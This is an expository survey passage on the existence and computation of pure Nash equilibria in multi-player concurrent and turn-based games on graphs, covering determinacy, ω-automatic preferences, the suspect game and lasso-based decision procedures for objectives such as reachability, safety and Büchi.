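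A discounted sum gives less weight to later rewards. With a discount factor β between 0 and 1, a play with rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … has payoff r₀ + βr₁ + β²r₂ + …. Brice proves that the constrained existence problem for these payoffs is at least as hard as the target discounted-sum problem, which is to decide, given rational numbers a, b, t and β, whether some infinite sequence of a's and b's has a discounted sum of exactly t. The reduction uses a game in which one player chooses a or b at every step and always receives zero, while another player collects the chosen rewards. Nobody can gain by deviating, so every profile is an equilibrium. An equilibrium in which the second player's payoff is exactly t therefore exists if and only if such a sequence exists.

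*The Stochastic Target Discounted-Sum Problem* (2026) solves a version of the problem that involves chance, but describes the original as open. Some cases are easy. With β = 1/3, a = 0, b = 1 and t = 3/4, a sequence that starts with 0 sums to at most 1/2, and one that starts with 1 sums to at least 1, so the answer is no. In general, rewards after step n can change the total by at most a constant times βⁿ. Brice uses this to show that a program can confirm every "no" for the constrained existence problem, since a payoff outside the bounds or a profitable deviation always shows up after finitely many steps. This method may never confirm a "yes", because the sum can keep approaching the target.

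Mean payoff, or limit average, is the long-run average reward per step. Since the average over the first n steps may not converge, the usual definition takes the lower limit as n grows. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (Najib, 2026) gives the example of two warehouse robots that serve two production lines. A delivery is worth 4 to the line that receives it, and each recovery from a blocked aisle costs both lines 1. If the robots alternate between the lines and the aisle is blocked before every delivery, each line gains 4 and loses 2 in every six steps, so its mean payoff is 1/3.

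*The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Limit-Average Games* (Ummels and Wojtczak, 2011) shows that the constrained existence problem remains decidable for pure strategies in concurrent games with mean-payoff goals, but becomes undecidable if players may randomise. Unlike an energy objective, mean payoff does not depend on any finite beginning of the play, so a player's running total at a given moment has no effect on her mean payoff.

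### Automata that compare plays

Researchers have usually needed a separate technique for each kind of payoff. Bruyère and Raskin instead represent a player's preference with an automaton that reads two plays in parallel, one state from each at a time, and accepts if the player prefers the second to the first. A preference is called ω-automatic if a deterministic parity automaton can recognise it in this way.

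If a player wants to reach a target as quickly as possible, for example, the automaton only has to read the two plays until one of them reaches the target, without counting steps. Automata can also express the ordered objectives above when the individual objectives are ω-regular, and preferences that depend on the past, such as preferring B to C only after a visit to A. They can handle discounted sums when β is 1/n for a whole number n > 1, but not mean payoffs in general. The preference need not be transitive, but an engineer can check efficiently from the automaton whether it is.

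The framework covers only turn-based games. Bruyère and Raskin use the lenient definition of equilibrium and prove that both existence problems are decidable when the bounds are given as lassos. A lasso is a play that consists of a finite path followed by a cycle repeated forever.

The algorithm uses a game with two provers and a challenger. The first prover builds the proposed equilibrium play, the challenger may deviate from it, and the second prover responds for the players who did not deviate. The first prover cannot see whether a deviation has occurred, so she cannot change the proposed play afterwards to make the deviation look unprofitable. The running time is exponential in the size of the graph and doubly exponential in the number of players.

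*An Automata-Based Approach to Games with ω-Automatic Preferences* (Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues, 2026) lowers this complexity and shows that both existence problems are PSPACE-complete. The method uses one automaton that reads a proposed play and branches to check every possible deviation from it. Its size grows with the sum of the sizes of the players' preference automata, whereas the earlier method depended on their product. The problem is already PSPACE-hard with a single player, where it amounts to finding a play that she would not exchange for any other.

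The same generality makes some design problems undecidable. Suppose one player, the leader, announces a strategy and the others respond with an equilibrium. Bruyère and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide whether the leader has a strategy that guarantees her at least a given payoff in every such equilibrium, even with only one other player. Checking whether a given strategy, represented as a finite-state machine, provides this guarantee is PSPACE-complete.

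ω-automatic preferences do not guarantee an equilibrium, even in a turn-based game. Suppose a single player can wait as long as she likes before moving to a target, and wants to reach it as late as possible but not never. Whatever step she chooses, waiting one step longer is better, and waiting forever is worst of all. Bruyère and Raskin prove that this cannot happen if every player's preference is an ω-automatic preorder that sorts plays into finitely many classes of equally good plays. Turn-based games with such preferences always have an equilibrium under the lenient definition, and each player needs only finite memory to play it.

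## When a pure equilibrium must exist and when it can fail

Turn-based games with ω-regular objectives (those a finite automaton can recognise) always have a pure equilibrium. *On Nash equilibria in stochastic games* (Chatterjee, Majumdar and Jurdziński, 2004) proved this even for turn-based games whose transitions involve chance, and showed that computing an equilibrium is in NP for parity objectives. Randomised strategies add little here. According to *Decision Problems for Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Games* (2009), if a randomised equilibrium makes each player either win or lose with certainty, then an equilibrium in finite-memory strategies gives the same result.

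### The proof for turn-based games

For games without chance, the proof is short and relies on determinacy. A game between two sides is determined if one of them has a pure strategy that wins whatever the other does. Donald Martin proved in 1975 that turn-based games between two sides are determined whenever the winning plays form a Borel set, and every ω-regular objective is a Borel set.

To apply this to many players, set up a separate two-sided game for each player, in which she tries to meet her objective and all the others try to stop her. Call a history "won" for a player if she has a strategy from there that guarantees her objective. After any other history, determinacy gives the others a joint strategy that guarantees she fails. The equilibrium then has two parts:

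1. As soon as the play reaches a history that is won for a player, she follows a strategy that guarantees her objective. Until then she can play anything. These choices produce a play π.
2. If a player leaves π, all the others stop pursuing their own objectives and use a joint strategy that makes her fail, provided they have one.

A player who wins on π has nothing to gain by deviating. If a player loses on π, no history along π was won for her, because she would then have followed a winning strategy. If she leaves π after some history h, the new history is not won for her either, because only she had a choice at h, and h would otherwise have been won for her too. The others can then make her fail, so she loses whether or not she deviates, and the profile is an equilibrium.

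Carrying out the threat may cost the other players their own objectives. A Nash equilibrium allows this, whereas a subgame-perfect equilibrium does not.

### Where simultaneous moves break the proof

Concurrent games are not always determined. In matching pennies, for example, neither Even nor Odd has a pure strategy that wins against both choices of the other. In *Multi-Player Discrete-Bidding Games; Determinacy, Equilibria, and Complexity*, Avni and Murra (2026) describe a test for determinacy that applies to any concurrent game between two coalitions. They solve the game twice as a turn-based game, with a different coalition revealing its actions first each time. The concurrent game is determined exactly when at least one coalition wins the version in which it goes first. Matching pennies fails the test because whichever player goes first loses.

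The argument about h no longer works when players move simultaneously, even if each player's game against the others is determined. When a player deviates, the others have already chosen their actions for the current step. They can only punish her from the next step onwards, and by then she may have won.

Suppose a referee joins matching pennies and chooses whether to count or cancel the round at the same time as Even and Odd choose their sides. If the round counts, the referee wins along with either Even or Odd. If she cancels it, everyone loses. Each game of one player against the other two is determined, because the referee can guarantee her own win by counting the round and can make either of the others lose by cancelling it. But the referee never cancels in an equilibrium, and when the round counts, the loser can win by turning over their coin, so the game has no pure equilibrium.

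The other players may also not know whom to punish. In the router example, the others can defeat any single player, because C can refuse the channel to A or to B, and A and B can make different choices to keep C from winning. But C cannot tell which device has deviated from a plan to end in ok, so no such plan is an equilibrium. The router example still has other equilibria, but the merged three-player game of Gutierrez and colleagues has none because of the same uncertainty.

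Even if players can randomise, a game with simultaneous moves and reachability objectives may have no exact equilibrium. Chatterjee and colleagues proved that, for every ε > 0, such a game has randomised strategies, depending only on the current state, from which no player can gain more than ε by deviating.

### A round of matching pennies before the game

Bouyer and colleagues use this failure in a construction that adds two states, here called start and exit, to a game G. In start, two players each choose heads or tails. If their choices match, the play moves to exit and stays there forever; if they differ, it enters G. By choosing how the players rank exit, one can reduce other questions about G to whether the extended game has an equilibrium.

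G must be a determined zero-sum game between players A and B. The first question is whether A can guarantee a win in G. In the extended game, B wins only by reaching exit, and A wins only by winning G.

- If A can guarantee a win in G, the extended game has no equilibrium. From a play that ends in exit, A would change her coin, enter G and win. From a play that enters G, B would change her coin and reach exit.
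- If A cannot guarantee a win, determinacy gives B a strategy in G that always defeats her. Let both players choose heads, with B planning to use that strategy if the play enters G. B wins, and A loses whatever she does, so this is an equilibrium.

The extended game therefore has an equilibrium exactly when A cannot guarantee a win. If G is turn-based and its objectives are ω-regular, deciding whether G has an equilibrium is trivial, but adding a single simultaneous move makes the decision as hard as the complement of the value problem.

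The same construction works when A has more than two levels of preference and wants to guarantee a result at least as good as a play π. She then ranks exit equal to the best plays that are strictly worse than π. Bouyer and colleagues assume that her ranking compares every pair of plays, that every non-empty set of plays has a maximal element, and that every set of plays with a lower bound has a minimal element. The first condition implies the other two if the ranking has finitely many levels.

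The second question is whether G has an equilibrium in which A does at least as well as in a given play ρ. Here G can have any number of players and any simultaneous moves, and does not need to be determined. A plays the opening round against another player, D. A considers exit as good as ρ, while D considers it strictly worse than every play of G. No equilibrium can end in exit, because D would change her coin to enter G. If the play enters G, A can change her coin to exit, so she stays only if the play is at least as good for her as ρ. The extended game therefore has an equilibrium exactly when G has one in which A does at least as well as in ρ.

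The condition on D is easy to overlook when every player either wins or loses. If D can lose in G, losing at exit is no worse for her, so she may have no reason to leave exit. The modeller can avoid this by adding a new player who has no choices in G and wins whenever play enters it. For example, to test whether the router C can win in equilibrium, C plays the opening round against such a player, and exit counts as a win for C. The extended network has no equilibrium, because C loses in all four of the router network's equilibria. If A takes C's place, an equilibrium exists.

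This method does not work directly for upper bounds, such as "is there an equilibrium in which A loses?" Exit gives A an alternative to G, so she can reject results that are too bad for her, but no alternative will make her reject a result because it is too good. The modeller could add an observer who wins exactly when A loses and set a lower bound for the observer. But the observer's objective is the opposite of A's and may be of a different type. If A has a Büchi objective, the observer has a co-Büchi objective, so a hardness result obtained this way would no longer be about Büchi games.

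When each player wants to meet all of several Büchi objectives, it is NP-hard to decide whether a game has an equilibrium in which every player loses. Bouyer and colleagues leave open whether deciding if any equilibrium exists in these games is also NP-hard or can be done in polynomial time.

### Turn-based games with more than two outcomes

The proof by guarantees and threats also works when players distinguish more than winning and losing. Le Roux and Pauly (2014), in *Equilibria in multi-player multi-outcome infinite sequential games*, use a player's best guarantee, which is roughly the strongest lower bound on her result that she can enforce from a given history. They prove that a turn-based game has a pure equilibrium under these assumptions:

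- Each player sorts outcomes into levels, and any two levels are comparable.
- For every player, threshold and history, the game in which one side tries to reach the threshold and the other tries to prevent it is determined, however the two sides divide the turns.
- After every history, each player has a strategy that achieves her best guarantee.
- If a player's best guarantee strictly improves at infinitely many of her turns, the outcome of the play satisfies all of these guarantees.

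The last two assumptions hold if each player has finitely many levels, because a guarantee can then improve only finitely often. Determinacy follows from Martin's theorem when the objectives are ω-regular. A turn-based game therefore has a pure equilibrium if its players rank ω-regular objectives by conjunction, disjunction, counting, maximising or lexicographic order.

The subset preorder does not satisfy the first assumption because it leaves some outcomes incomparable. Le Roux and Pauly point out that a player who builds a play step by step from such guarantees may later regret an earlier choice. *Infinite sequential Nash equilibrium* (Le Roux, 2013) covers preferences with incomparable outcomes as long as they contain no infinite chain of ever better outcomes. One can extend such a preference to a complete ranking and find an equilibrium for that ranking. For the subset preorder, one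 can rank sets of objectives by size, because a set that strictly contains another has more members. An equilibrium for the complete ranking is also an equilibrium for the original preference under the lenient definition, but it may not be one under the strict definition.

With infinitely many levels, existence can fail, as it did for the player who wants to reach a target as late as possible but not never. Le Roux and Pauly show how closely such failures are tied to preferences of this kind. For Borel outcome functions and comparable levels, they prove that two statements are equivalent:

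- Whenever a player can leave a play at later and later points with ever better results, the play itself is better for her than all of those results.
- Every game obtained by pruning the original until it has finitely many choices at each point has an equilibrium.

A game that violates the first statement may still have an equilibrium, although one of its pruned versions does not.

With numerical payoffs, a pure equilibrium exists if each turn offers finitely many choices and the payoff of a limit of plays is always at least as high as the limit of their payoffs. Discounted sums on a finite graph meet this payoff condition. For any Borel payoffs with an upper bound, including mean payoffs on a finite graph, Le Roux and Pauly prove that for every ε > 0 there is an equilibrium in which no player can gain more than ε by deviating.

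### Simultaneous moves that preserve determinacy

Some simultaneous moves do no harm. Bordais, Bouyer and Le Roux (2021), in *From Local to Global Determinacy in Concurrent Graph Games*, identify them for two players by looking at the transition table of each state separately. Let player A choose the row and player B the column, and mark any set of next states as good for A. The table is determined if, for every possible marking, some row contains only marked states or some column contains none. The following table passes:

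| | B chooses 1 | B chooses 2 | B chooses 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chooses 1 | x | x | z |
| A chooses 2 | x | y | y |
| A chooses 3 | z | y | z |

For example, if only z is marked, column 2 contains no marked state. If x and y are marked, row 2 contains only marked states. Swapping the y in the centre with the z in the bottom right corner makes the table fail, because with only z marked, no row is all z and every column contains a z.

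Bordais and colleagues prove that if every table in a game without chance is determined, the whole game is determined for every Borel objective. They start from a version in which B sees A's action before responding, then translate B's strategy back to the original game. Suppose B's responses to A's three actions lead to x, x and y. Then no single action of A's guarantees avoiding both x and y. Since the table is determined, B has a single action, column 2, that leads to x or y whatever A does, and she can use it without seeing A's choice. For parity objectives on a finite graph, the winner can use a strategy that depends only on the current state.

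Conversely, for every table that fails the test and every Borel objective that some plays meet and others do not, the paper gives a game that is not determined and contains no other failing table. The test is practical for small tables because a state with k possible successors has 2ᵏ markings, or 1,024 if k is ten.

In a two-player game where each player simply wins or loses, determinacy for both objectives is enough for a pure equilibrium, even if the objectives are not opposites:

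- If one player can guarantee her objective, let her do so and let the other choose a best reply.
- If neither can, each has a strategy that always makes the other fail. When both use these strategies, both lose and neither can gain by deviating.

This reasoning does not extend to three players. In the referee game, only the referee can stop Even and Odd from winning, and she would lose by doing so. A failed table also does not rule out an equilibrium, as the router example shows.

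Avni and Murra found a class of concurrent games that always have pure equilibria, with any number of players. In a discrete-bidding game, each player has a budget of whole coins. At every step all players bid at once, and the highest bidder chooses the next move and divides her bid among the others. Histories record the bids, so everyone can see who deviated. If each state has a fixed order of players for breaking ties and another for distributing leftover coins, the game is determined between any two coalitions. Under these rules, a pure equilibrium exists when each player either wins or loses.

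Whether the game is determined can depend on how ties are broken. In one example, four players have one coin each, and players 1 and 2 form a coalition against 3 and 4. In ties between two players, 3 beats 1, 1 beats 4, 4 beats 2 and 2 beats 3. No fixed order can produce this cycle. If each coalition bids with one player, the game is matching pennies. Neither coalition can guarantee a win by bidding with both players or with neither, so the game is not determined.

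A designer can check for a fixed order just by reading the auction rules. But working out which coalition wins is PSPACE-hard, even if the goal is only to reach a target and the budgets are written in unary, with one symbol per coin.

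## Reducing many players to two: the suspect game

An engineer has to check whether a concurrent game has a pure equilibrium unless it belongs to a class that always does. A table was enough for the router example, which has only eight profiles, but there are infinitely many profiles if players can keep making choices forever. Bouyer and colleagues replace the search through profiles with a turn-based game between two players, Eve and Adam, which they call the suspect game. Eve proposes joint moves for the original players, and Adam tries to show that one of those players would gain by deviating. An engineer can then use existing algorithms for two-player turn-based games to look for equilibria in the original many-player game.

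### Suspects

Suppose the players plan the joint move m in state s, but the play continues in state s′. A player is a suspect if she could have caused this alone, by changing only her own action:

Susp((s, s′), m) = { A : Tab(s, m[A ↦ a]) = s′ for some action a in Mov(s, A) }

Here m[A ↦ a] is the joint move in which A plays a and everyone else plays as in m. If s′ is the state that m leads to, every player is a suspect, because each player can keep her planned action. This convention is sensible because a player who has followed the plan so far may still deviate later. If no single player could have caused s′, there are no suspects.

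In the router example, the plan (0, 0) in s0 leads to ok. If the network enters x instead, the suspects are A and B, because either could have asked alone. C is not a suspect because it has no choice in s0. If the plan in x is a grant to A and the network enters pB, only C is a suspect.

Over a longer history, a player remains a suspect only if she is one at every step. The suspects are exactly the players who have a strategy that produces this history when everyone else follows the plan.

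### The rules of the game

The suspect game H(G, π) depends on the original game G and on a reference play π, which is the play that the engineer wants to test as an equilibrium outcome. A configuration consists of a state of G and a set P of suspects. The game begins in the starting state with all players in P. From a configuration (t, P), each round goes as follows:

1. Eve proposes a joint move m that is available in t.
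2. Adam sees the proposal and chooses the next state t′. If m leads to t′, he obeys Eve.
3. The new configuration is (t′, P ∩ Susp((t, t′), m)).

If Adam obeys, the set of suspects stays the same. If he does not, every player who could not have caused t′ alone drops out for good. As the set can never grow, it stops changing at some point. Write λ for the set that remains. Eve wins if the states visited form a play ρ with

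ρ ≲ π in A's preference relation, for every player A in λ.

Eve wins if no player who remains a suspect forever does better than on the reference play. If λ is empty, no single player's deviation could have produced the play, and Eve wins automatically. The rules can let Adam choose any state because an impossible choice only makes him lose.

Adam chooses after seeing Eve's proposal, although the original players act simultaneously. This gives him no unfair advantage, because a player who deviates from a Nash equilibrium can also choose her action as if she knew the others' strategies.

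In the three-player game of Gutierrez and colleagues, the set of suspects can shrink twice. Suppose Eve proposes the reference play on which players 1 and 2 both start with a and neither reaches her goal. In the merged version, Adam responds by moving to the merged state, with players 1 and 2 as suspects. Eve must now propose whom player 3 selects and what player 3 guesses. If player 3 selects player 1 and guesses her action correctly, Adam moves to the state where player 1 has reached her goal. Player 1 could have caused this by switching her action, and player 3 by changing her guess, but player 3 is no longer a suspect. Only player 1 remains, and she does better than on the reference play, so Eve loses. Eve loses in the same way if player 3 selects player 2, and if player 3 guesses wrong, the selected player reaches her goal at once.

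### Two runs on the router example

First let the reference play be s0, ok, ok, …, on which C wins and A and B lose. Eve proposes (0, 0), and Adam moves to x instead of ok. The configuration is now x with the suspects A and B, and Eve has to propose a grant:

- If she proposes a grant to A, Adam obeys. The network stays in pA forever, A and B remain suspects, and A wins although she loses on the reference play.
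- If she proposes a grant to B, Adam obeys again, and B does better than on the reference play.

Eve loses either way. Proposing (1, 1) in s0 does not help, because A and B are again the suspects if Adam moves to x. So no equilibrium ends in ok, as the table of eight profiles also showed. If the model instead has separate states xA and xB, Adam's move to xA leaves only A as a suspect, and Eve can respond with a grant to B.

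Now let the reference play be s0, x, pA, pA, …, on which A wins and B and C lose. Eve proposes (1, 0) in s0 and a grant to A in x. Adam has the following options:

| Eve's proposal | Adam moves to | Remaining suspects | Does a suspect do better than on the reference play? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) in s0 | x, as proposed | A, B, C | not yet decided |
| (1, 0) in s0 | ok | A, B | no: A now loses, and B still loses |
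| (1, 0) in s0 | any other state | none | no |
| grant to A in x | pA, as proposed | A, B, C | no: this is the reference play |
| grant to A in x | pB | C | no: C still loses |
| grant to A in x | any other state | none | no |

Since nobody has a choice in the final states, Adam can only obey or lose all his suspects there. Eve wins in every case, so the play through x to pA is the outcome of an equilibrium in which A asks, B stays quiet and C grants the channel to A.

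Eve could also have proposed (0, 1) in s0, because A and B are again the suspects if Adam moves to ok. This gives the odd equilibrium in which B asks and A receives the channel. Exchanging A and B gives the two equilibria that end in pB.

### Trigger profiles

The proof that the method is correct uses an intermediate notion. A strategy profile σ is a trigger profile for π from a state s if

Out(s, σ[A ↦ τ]) ≲ π

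in A's preference relation, for every player A and every strategy τ of that player. The condition compares deviations with π, and σ itself may produce a different play. Suppose, for example, that players only win or lose, and that under some profile each player loses whatever she does alone. This profile is then a trigger profile for every play of the game. If a trigger profile for π also has π as its outcome, the condition is exactly the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

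Bouyer and colleagues prove that G has a trigger profile for π from s if and only if Eve has a winning strategy in H(G, π) from s with all players as suspects. The outcome of the profile is the sequence of states that the suspect game visits when Adam always obeys.

A trigger profile σ gives Eve a strategy in which she proposes, after each history, the joint move that σ prescribes. In any resulting play, if a player A remains a suspect forever, then at every step A had an action that leads to the state Adam chose while the others follow σ. These actions make up a strategy τ for A, and the states visited are the outcome of σ[A ↦ τ]. This outcome is no better for A than π, because σ is a trigger profile. The same holds for every other remaining suspect, so Eve wins.

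Conversely, suppose Eve has a winning strategy. The players of G see only the states the play has visited, but they can reconstruct the suspect game from these, because the states are Adam's choices and Eve's strategy determines the proposals between them. After each history, every player takes the action that Eve's next proposal assigns to her. If a player A deviates while the others keep to this profile, her action alone can account for each new state, so she remains a suspect forever. Because Eve's strategy is winning, the resulting play is no better for A than π, so the profile is a trigger profile.

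### The correctness theorem

The theorem of Bouyer and colleagues states that G has a Nash equilibrium from s with outcome π if and only if H(G, π) has a play ρ, starting in s with all players as suspects, that meets three conditions:

1. The states along ρ form the play π.
2. Adam always obeys Eve along ρ.
3. From every configuration along ρ, Eve has a strategy that makes her win the whole play, counting the part of ρ already played.

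The configurations in condition 3 include those in which Eve has made her proposal and Adam is about to choose. This matters when two joint moves lead to the same state but only one of them is safe against deviations, because Eve must have proposed the safe one.

Suppose first that G has an equilibrium with outcome π. This equilibrium is a trigger profile for π, so Eve has a winning strategy whose proposals produce π when Adam obeys. Let ρ be the play in which Eve follows this strategy and Adam always obeys. Then ρ meets conditions 1 and 2 by construction, and it meets condition 3 because Eve can continue with the same winning strategy from any point.

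Conversely, suppose that some play ρ meets the three conditions. Let Eve make the proposals along ρ while Adam obeys, and switch to the strategy from condition 3 as soon as he disobeys. If Adam always obeys, the outcome is π, so no player does better than in π. If he disobeys, condition 3 ensures that Eve wins. This strategy is therefore winning and produces π when Adam obeys, so the corresponding trigger profile for π is a Nash equilibrium with outcome π.

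The proof does not assume that G is finite, and it requires of preferences only that every play be at least as good as itself. The theorem therefore holds even for Presburger objectives, although no algorithm can decide whether an equilibrium exists for them. Eve's winning condition is then so complex that no algorithm can solve all the resulting two-player games.

With ω-regular objectives, the suspect game is determined even when G is not, because Eve and Adam take turns. If Eve has no winning strategy, Adam has one, and he can respond to each of her strategies with a deviation that benefits some player. For the lenient definition of equilibrium, only the winning condition changes, so that Eve wins if no remaining suspect gets a play strictly better than π.

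Later work changes what a configuration records. *Robust Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (Brenguier, 2013) adapts the construction to groups of players who deviate together. Brice uses a similar game that records who has deviated rather than who might have. *Games on graphs with a public signal monitoring* (2017) proves a corresponding theorem for players who observe a public signal.

### Staying in the winning region

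Condition 3 is awkward to check directly because whether Eve can win from a configuration may depend on the path that led there. It doesn't depend on the path if preferences are prefix-independent, meaning that a finite beginning never affects how a player ranks a play. Mean payoff and all the single objectives except reachability and safety are prefix-independent.

Eve's winning condition is then prefix-independent too. Whether she wins depends on which suspects remain and how they rank the play, and once the game has reached a given configuration, the moves before it affect neither. Her winning region W is the set of configurations from which she has a winning strategy. Condition 3 now requires only that ρ stay in W, so an algorithm can compute W and then search for a suitable path inside it.

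For safety objectives, this shortcut can reject an equilibrium. Consider a game with one robot and two states. The robot starts in a collision state d, moves to a harmless state t and stays there forever. It wants to avoid d but has no choices. The robot loses on the only play, d, t, t, …, which is an equilibrium outcome because no deviation exists. But the configuration t with the robot as the suspect is not in W, because a play that started in t would avoid d, so the robot would win and do better than on the reference play. The play d, t, t, … therefore leaves W, even though the robot has already lost by visiting d and Eve has therefore won. An algorithm for safety objectives has to take into account which players have already lost when a deviation occurs.

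Reachability objectives also depend on the beginning of a play, but the shortcut is still correct for them. A player who wins on π cannot do better by deviating. If a player loses on π, she never visits her target along it, so no finite prefix of π already satisfies her objective.

### The size of the suspect game

The number of reachable configurations in the suspect game is polynomial in the size of G, provided that the input contains the full transition table. This holds even though each configuration contains a set of players, and n players have 2ⁿ subsets.

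Suppose a deviation in some state leaves k suspects. Each suspect has at least two actions in that state, the planned one and one that causes the deviation, so the table has at least 2ᵏ entries for this state alone. Afterwards the set of suspects can only shrink, so at most 2ᵏ sets can still arise, which is no more than the size of the table.

Let |States| be the number of states and |Tab| the size of the table. As long as everyone is a suspect, Eve has at most one configuration for each state and Adam at most one for each table entry, which makes at most |States| + |Tab| together. After a deviation, there are at most |Tab| possible sets of suspects, and again at most |States| + |Tab| configurations for each set. Bouyer and colleagues arrive at the following bound for the total:

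(|States| + |Tab|) · (1 + (|States| + |Tab|) · |Tab|)

The actual number is often much smaller. The router example has five states and seven non-empty sets of players, so there are at most 35 configurations for Eve with at least one suspect, but only eleven can arise.

With thirty devices in the router network, a single unexpected request can make all of them suspects. They have 2^30 subsets, as many as the table for s0 has entries. The suspect game is small only compared with such a table, so the argument gives no polynomial bound if the input uses the compact encoding with formulas instead.

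Only the winning condition of the suspect game depends on the reference play π, so an algorithm can build the configurations and moves once and use them for every candidate. If each player either wins or loses, the winning condition depends only on the set L of players who lose on π. In Bhaduri's restatement, Eve wins if every player in L who remains a suspect forever loses again. A game with n players therefore has at most 2ⁿ different winning conditions, even if it has infinitely many plays.

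### Why lassos are enough

An algorithm still needs a finite list of candidates for π. Bouyer and colleagues prove that it only has to consider lassos made of a finite path followed by a repeated cycle, each of length at most |States|². If a finite game has a Nash equilibrium with outcome ρ, it also has one whose outcome is such a lasso, and every player ranks that lasso equal to ρ.

This result assumes that each player is indifferent between two plays that visit the same states and visit the same states infinitely often. All nine single objectives meet this assumption, and so do ordered objectives built from them.

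The proof builds the path by removing detours from ρ. The next target is always the first state on ρ that the new path has not yet visited. At each state along the way, the new path takes the same step that ρ takes when it last leaves that state before reaching the target. For example, if a robot moves back and forth between a ward and a corridor a hundred times before taking the lift, the new path visits the ward and the corridor once each and then goes to the lift.

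Between two targets, the path never repeats a state. As there are at most |States| targets, its length is at most about half of |States|². The proof builds the cycle in the same way from a late part of ρ, where the play has already visited everything it ever visits and only states that recur forever still appear. A few extra steps connect the path to the cycle and close the cycle. The lengths are then at most

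1 + (|States| − 1)(|States| + 2)/2

each, or 5,050 for a game with a hundred states.

The new play also needs strategies that make it an equilibrium. At each position on the lasso, the players remember which position on ρ it copies and make the joint move that the old equilibrium prescribes there. If someone deviates, they respond as they would have to the same deviation from ρ. The play after the deviation then visits the same states, and visits the same ones infinitely often, as the corresponding deviation from ρ. The deviation is therefore not profitable, since otherwise the old profile would not have been an equilibrium.

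Without the assumption, removing detours can change the result. If the robot has to return exactly as many trolleys as it takes, a shorter path may omit some of the returns but none of the pickups. If the engineer has added memory to the states because an objective depends on the order of visits, the bound applies to the larger number of states.

### Turn-based games

In a turn-based game, the set of suspects contains either all players or, after a deviation, only one. With n players, Eve therefore has at most n + 1 configurations for each state, not counting those without suspects.

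After the deviation, Adam can choose any available successor in A's own states, because A could have caused any of those transitions. In the other players' states he has to obey Eve, since otherwise A would no longer be a suspect. The suspect game is then the game of A against all the others, with Adam playing for A and Eve for the coalition. The existence proof for turn-based games used these same coalition games for its threats.

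### Why randomised strategies do not fit

The definition of a suspect compares what happened with a single planned move, which may not exist if players randomise. Suppose both devices in the router example should request the channel with probability one half. If A always requests it instead, the network still enters x with probability one half, because B's choice alone now determines whether it does. Even if the players repeated this step forever, the states would not reveal that A had deviated. Bouyer and colleagues therefore consider the set of suspects hard even to define for randomised strategies, and they see no obvious way to adapt the construction to such strategies or to games with random transitions.

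Punishing a known deviator can also be a problem. Henzinger and Thejaswini (2026), in *Algorithms for Equilibria in Concurrent Stopping Games*, point out that the punishing players may have to randomise without a common source of randomness. A single player like Eve therefore cannot represent them. Suppose two players can punish a third only if both choose the same side of a coin and she chooses the other. A single player choosing for both could toss one coin and punish her with probability one half. If the two randomise independently, she can keep that probability to at most one quarter.

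Chance generally makes the exact constrained existence problem undecidable, so Henzinger and Thejaswini offer two alternatives for stopping games, which reach a final state with probability 1 whatever the players do.

An alternative algorithm solves the problem approximately. It answers "yes" if an equilibrium meets the payoff bounds, and "no" if not even an ε-equilibrium (a profile from which no player can gain more than ε by deviating) meets the bounds widened by ε. Otherwise, it may give either answer. Instead of tracking suspects, it uses only two numbers per player for each profile: her expected payoff and the highest expected payoff she could get by deviating. It runs in exponential time.

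The other alternative changes how players judge a profile. Optimists look only at the best payoff that has positive probability, and pessimists only at the worst. The constrained existence problem then becomes NP-complete, even with simultaneous moves and randomised strategies. Players in this model see each other's actions and no longer care about exact probabilities. They can therefore follow a plan that punishes a player only when she takes an action that the plan gives probability zero.

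## Deciding existence when each player has one goal

The suspect game and the bound on lassos make finding an equilibrium a finite task. When each player has a single objective, one procedure works for nearly all the types of objective listed earlier. The type of objective determines what Eve has to achieve in the suspect game, which affects how hard the whole problem is.

### The common procedure

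Bouyer and colleagues solve the constrained existence problem in four steps:

1. Guess a lasso that starts in the initial state and meets the bounds, together with a joint move for each of its transitions.
2. Note the set L of players who lose on this lasso.
3. Solve the suspect game for L, in which Eve wins if every player in L who remains a suspect forever loses again.
4. Check that Adam cannot leave the lasso at any point and reach a configuration from which Eve fails to win.

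Without bounds, the procedure accepts any lasso in step 1 and solves the plain existence problem.

The algorithm "guesses" in the technical sense that the answer is "yes" if at least one possible guess passes all the checks. If steps 3 and 4 run in polynomial time, the problem is in NP, because the lasso has polynomial length and so serves as a short proof that an equilibrium exists. A real program cannot guess and has to search for the lasso.

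### What Eve has to achieve

If every player has a reachability objective, Eve is playing a safety game. She must avoid configurations where the current state is a target of some player in L who is still a suspect. If the play enters one, Adam can obey Eve from then on, so the set of suspects no longer changes. It then contains a player who has reached her target although she loses on the lasso.

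An algorithm solves this game by starting with the set of bad configurations and working backwards. It repeatedly adds every configuration in which Adam can move into the set, or in which all of Eve's proposals lead into it. When there is nothing more to add, Eve wins from every configuration outside the set.

In the original router example, A and B lose on the lasso that ends in ok. The bad configurations for this lasso are pA with A as a suspect and pB with B as a suspect. The algorithm next adds x with both devices as suspects, because every grant Eve could propose leads to a bad configuration. It then adds s0, because Adam can always take the play to x by obeying if Eve proposes different actions for the two devices and disobeying if she proposes equal ones. Eve cannot win from s0, so the lasso fails the check.

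With safety objectives, Eve must make the play visit a forbidden state of every remaining suspect in L. She cannot fix the order of these visits in advance, because Adam may block one and leave another open. The algorithm therefore records which players have already lost, using up to 2ᵏ copies of the game for k players. That would be too many if L contained most of the players in a large system.

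Bouyer and colleagues avoid the problem by solving the game separately after each possible deviation. Only the suspects matter after a deviation, and the transition table is large whenever there are many suspects, so the copies of the game fit within a polynomial bound. The algorithm also ignores players who had lost before the deviation, so it correctly accepts the earlier example of the robot that starts in a collision.

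Büchi objectives lead to a co-Büchi game. Eve must ensure that the play visits the targets of the remaining suspects in L only finitely often. Since the set of suspects eventually stops changing, this reduces to the single condition that configurations combining a suspect from L with one of that suspect's targets occur only finitely often.

If the players have co-Büchi objectives, Eve needs the play to keep returning, for every remaining suspect in L, to the states that this player wants to visit only finitely often. Because all of these visits have to recur, Eve can wait for them in a fixed order. She waits for a visit that counts against one player, then for one that counts against the next, and starts again after the last. A counter from 0 to k replaces the 2ᵏ copies, and the game can be solved in polynomial time even when L is large.

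If the players have Rabin objectives, Eve must satisfy the complement, a Streett objective, for each player in L. She can combine these objectives into a single Streett game by pooling all their pairs and treating a player's pairs as satisfied once that player is no longer a suspect. The same method covers parity objectives, because each is a Rabin objective with one pair for every even number, requiring that the number appears infinitely often and that no smaller odd number does.

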